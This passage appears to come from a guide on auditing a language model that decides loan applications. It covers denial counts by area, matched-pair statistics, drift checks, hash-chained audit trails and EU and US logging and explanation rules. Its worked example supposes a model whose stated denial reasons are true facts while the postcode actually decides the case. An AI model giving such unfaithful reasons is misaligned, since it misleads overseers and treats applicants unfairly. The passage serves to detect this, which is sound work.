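The entries in the loan record's `reasons` field are hard to count because the model can write "debt ratio on the high side" for one applicant and "repayments too large" for another. The lender could add a `main_reason` field with a fixed list of values, including "other" so that the model doesn't have to force an unusual case into the wrong category.

Suppose the lender lets the model decide applications with debt ratios from 36% to 45%, where the policy leaves room for judgement. An auditor takes 200 of these from each of two areas and counts the denials:

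| Main reason for denial | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 18 | 20 |
| Short time in job | 12 | 34 |
| Income not confirmed | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 62 |

The model denied 20% of applicants in Area A and 31% in Area B. The gap of 22 denials comes entirely from "short time in job", since the differences for the other two reasons cancel out.

This would be less troubling if many more people in Area B had recently changed jobs. The auditor checks the applications and finds 60 people in Area A and 68 in Area B who have been in their jobs for less than a year. The model treated this fact more harshly in Area B, where it denied 34 of the 68 (50%) for that reason, compared with 12 of the 60 (20%) in Area A.

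Next, the auditor looks for near-identical cases. Suppose there are 30 pairs, each with one applicant from each area, where the debt ratios are within a percentage point and the times in the job within three months. The model made the same decision for both people in 21 pairs. In eight of the other nine, it denied only the applicant from Area B, and in one it denied only the applicant from Area A. If the area made no difference, either applicant would be equally likely to be the one denied. The chance of a split at least as uneven as eight to one, in either direction, is

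$$2 \times \frac{9 + 1}{2^9} \approx 0.04$$

This is good evidence of a problem but not proof, because the applicants may differ in ways the auditor didn't match, such as type of employer. The lender can test the postcode's effect directly by rerunning the applications with only the postcodes swapped. Without the counts, the lender might never have thought to run this test, because each denial gives a true fact as its reason.

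The auditor should take the facts from the applications where possible, not from the model's fields. If the model misread start dates more often in Area B, an audit based on its fields would miss the mistake. An auditor who makes many comparisons will also find some gaps by chance. With 200 comparisons and a 5% threshold, about ten would look significant even if nothing were wrong.

The lender could do all of this even if the model had written only free-text explanations. Another model could sort them into categories, although it would make mistakes of its own.

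Records also help the lender notice drift, a change in how the model behaves. Suppose the model returns "unknown" for 5% of 1,000 applications in a typical month. With only chance variation, the figure would usually stay between about 3.6% and 6.4%, so a month at 9% needs investigating. The applicants may have changed, or the model may have. If the lender reruns the same 200 old applications every month, the applicants stay the same, so any difference beyond the model's usual variation between runs must come from a change in the system.

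A single count can be misleading. In *Conflicted Records*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) tested a model on 115 questions designed to bring out stereotypes about age. Step-by-step prompting cut the share of stereotyped answers from 51.3% to zero, but the model chose the neutral option for 108 of the 115 questions. Subasi and Chudziak warn against mistaking such blanket suppression for a real improvement. The neutral answer was correct because the questions didn't contain enough information to choose anyone. The count therefore doesn't show whether the model used good judgement or chose the neutral option out of habit. Similarly, a lender whose wrongful denials fall to zero should check whether the model has started referring every applicant.

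Subasi and Chudziak's system stores each claim with an identifier and the passage it concerns. One model argues that certain passages contain stereotypes, another argues for keeping certain passages, and three more vote on the claims. A program then checks, without calling another model, whether any text in the verdict is marked both to be changed and to be kept.

Subasi and Chudziak define the check quite loosely. It divides the number of passages that appear on both sides by the total number of different passages, and reports a problem only if the result is above 0.85. If each side has three passages and they share one, the result is 1/5, so the check misses a direct contradiction. The lender could use a stricter rule and flag any record that quotes the same line of a payslip for two conflicting findings.

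### What else the lender has to keep

The record alone isn't enough to reconstruct how the system reached a decision. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version was running, which prompt and settings it used, who approved them, and whether anyone made emergency changes. Ojewale and colleagues say organizations often scatter this information across configuration files, software logs and emails.

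For the loan system, the audit trail should contain at least these items:

| Item | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| The application exactly as the model received it | To check the quotations and rerun the case |
| Model version, prompt and settings such as temperature | To reproduce the conditions and trace drift |
| Schema version, including field descriptions | To know what each field meant and which values the model could choose |
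| Versions of the masking software and the decision program | To find decisions affected by a bug or a changed rule |
| The raw output, including any free-text reasoning | To see the order of the fields and anything the record left out |
| Failed attempts and error messages | To see whether the decision changed between retries |
| Human changes, with the old value, new value, name, time and reason | To separate the model's decision from the loan officer's |
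| Approvals and exceptions | To find out who allowed the system to run this way |

Auditors can easily overlook the schema version. If the lender adds "unknown" as an option in a field in June, a "no" from May may mean something different from a "no" in July. An auditor who combined the two months could mistake the effect of the new option for a change in the applicants.

The trail also has to be hard to alter without detection. Ojewale and colleagues do this with a hash chain. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code. If $e_n$ is the $n$th entry in the trail and $H$ is the hash function, then

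$$h_n = H(e_n, h_{n-1})$$

Each hash depends on the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. But someone with full control of the log could change an entry and recalculate every later hash, or delete the latest entries. The lender can protect against both by regularly sending the newest hash to an outside party. Ojewale and colleagues suggest external timestamping and digital signatures for stronger protection.

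They also suggest storing hashes and redacted summaries in the trail to protect privacy, and keeping the full data in a more restricted log. The lender would need both, because it could use a hash to confirm that a payslip is the original but couldn't recreate the payslip from the hash.

Ojewale and colleagues state that an audit trail provides traceability, not causal explanation. The trail can show that the lender changed the prompt on Monday and that denials rose on Tuesday, but not that the change caused the rise. To test that, the lender would have to rerun Tuesday's applications with the old prompt, which the trail makes possible.

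### Legal duties to log and explain

The loan system would probably count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, included assessing people's creditworthiness when the EU published it in 2024. Ojewale and colleagues describe Article 12 as requiring high-risk systems to keep automatic logs so that regulators can verify whether a system operated as intended.

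Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the EU's deadline for Annex III systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. The requirements for risk management, data governance and human oversight stayed the same. A separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI has applied since August 2, 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Act will take full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's requirements for high-risk systems excessive and argues that the delay only provides more time.

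Article 86 of the Act, as published in 2024, gives people significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has long entitled applicants to specific reasons when a lender turns them down. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements that law, has required those reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered. Rules in both places can change, so the lender should check the current official texts before designing its logs and notices.

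A good audit trail could meet much of a logging requirement even if the model's stated reasons were unfaithful, because the log would still accurately record what the system received and produced. A duty to give the actual reasons is harder to meet, because a notice that gives "short time in job" as the reason is wrong if the postcode decided the case.

Computing the decision in code makes the notice easier to write, but the lender would still have to check how the model filled in the fields. If the model makes the decision instead, a result like the eight-to-one split between Area B and Area A would give the lender good reason to doubt the notices it had already sent.
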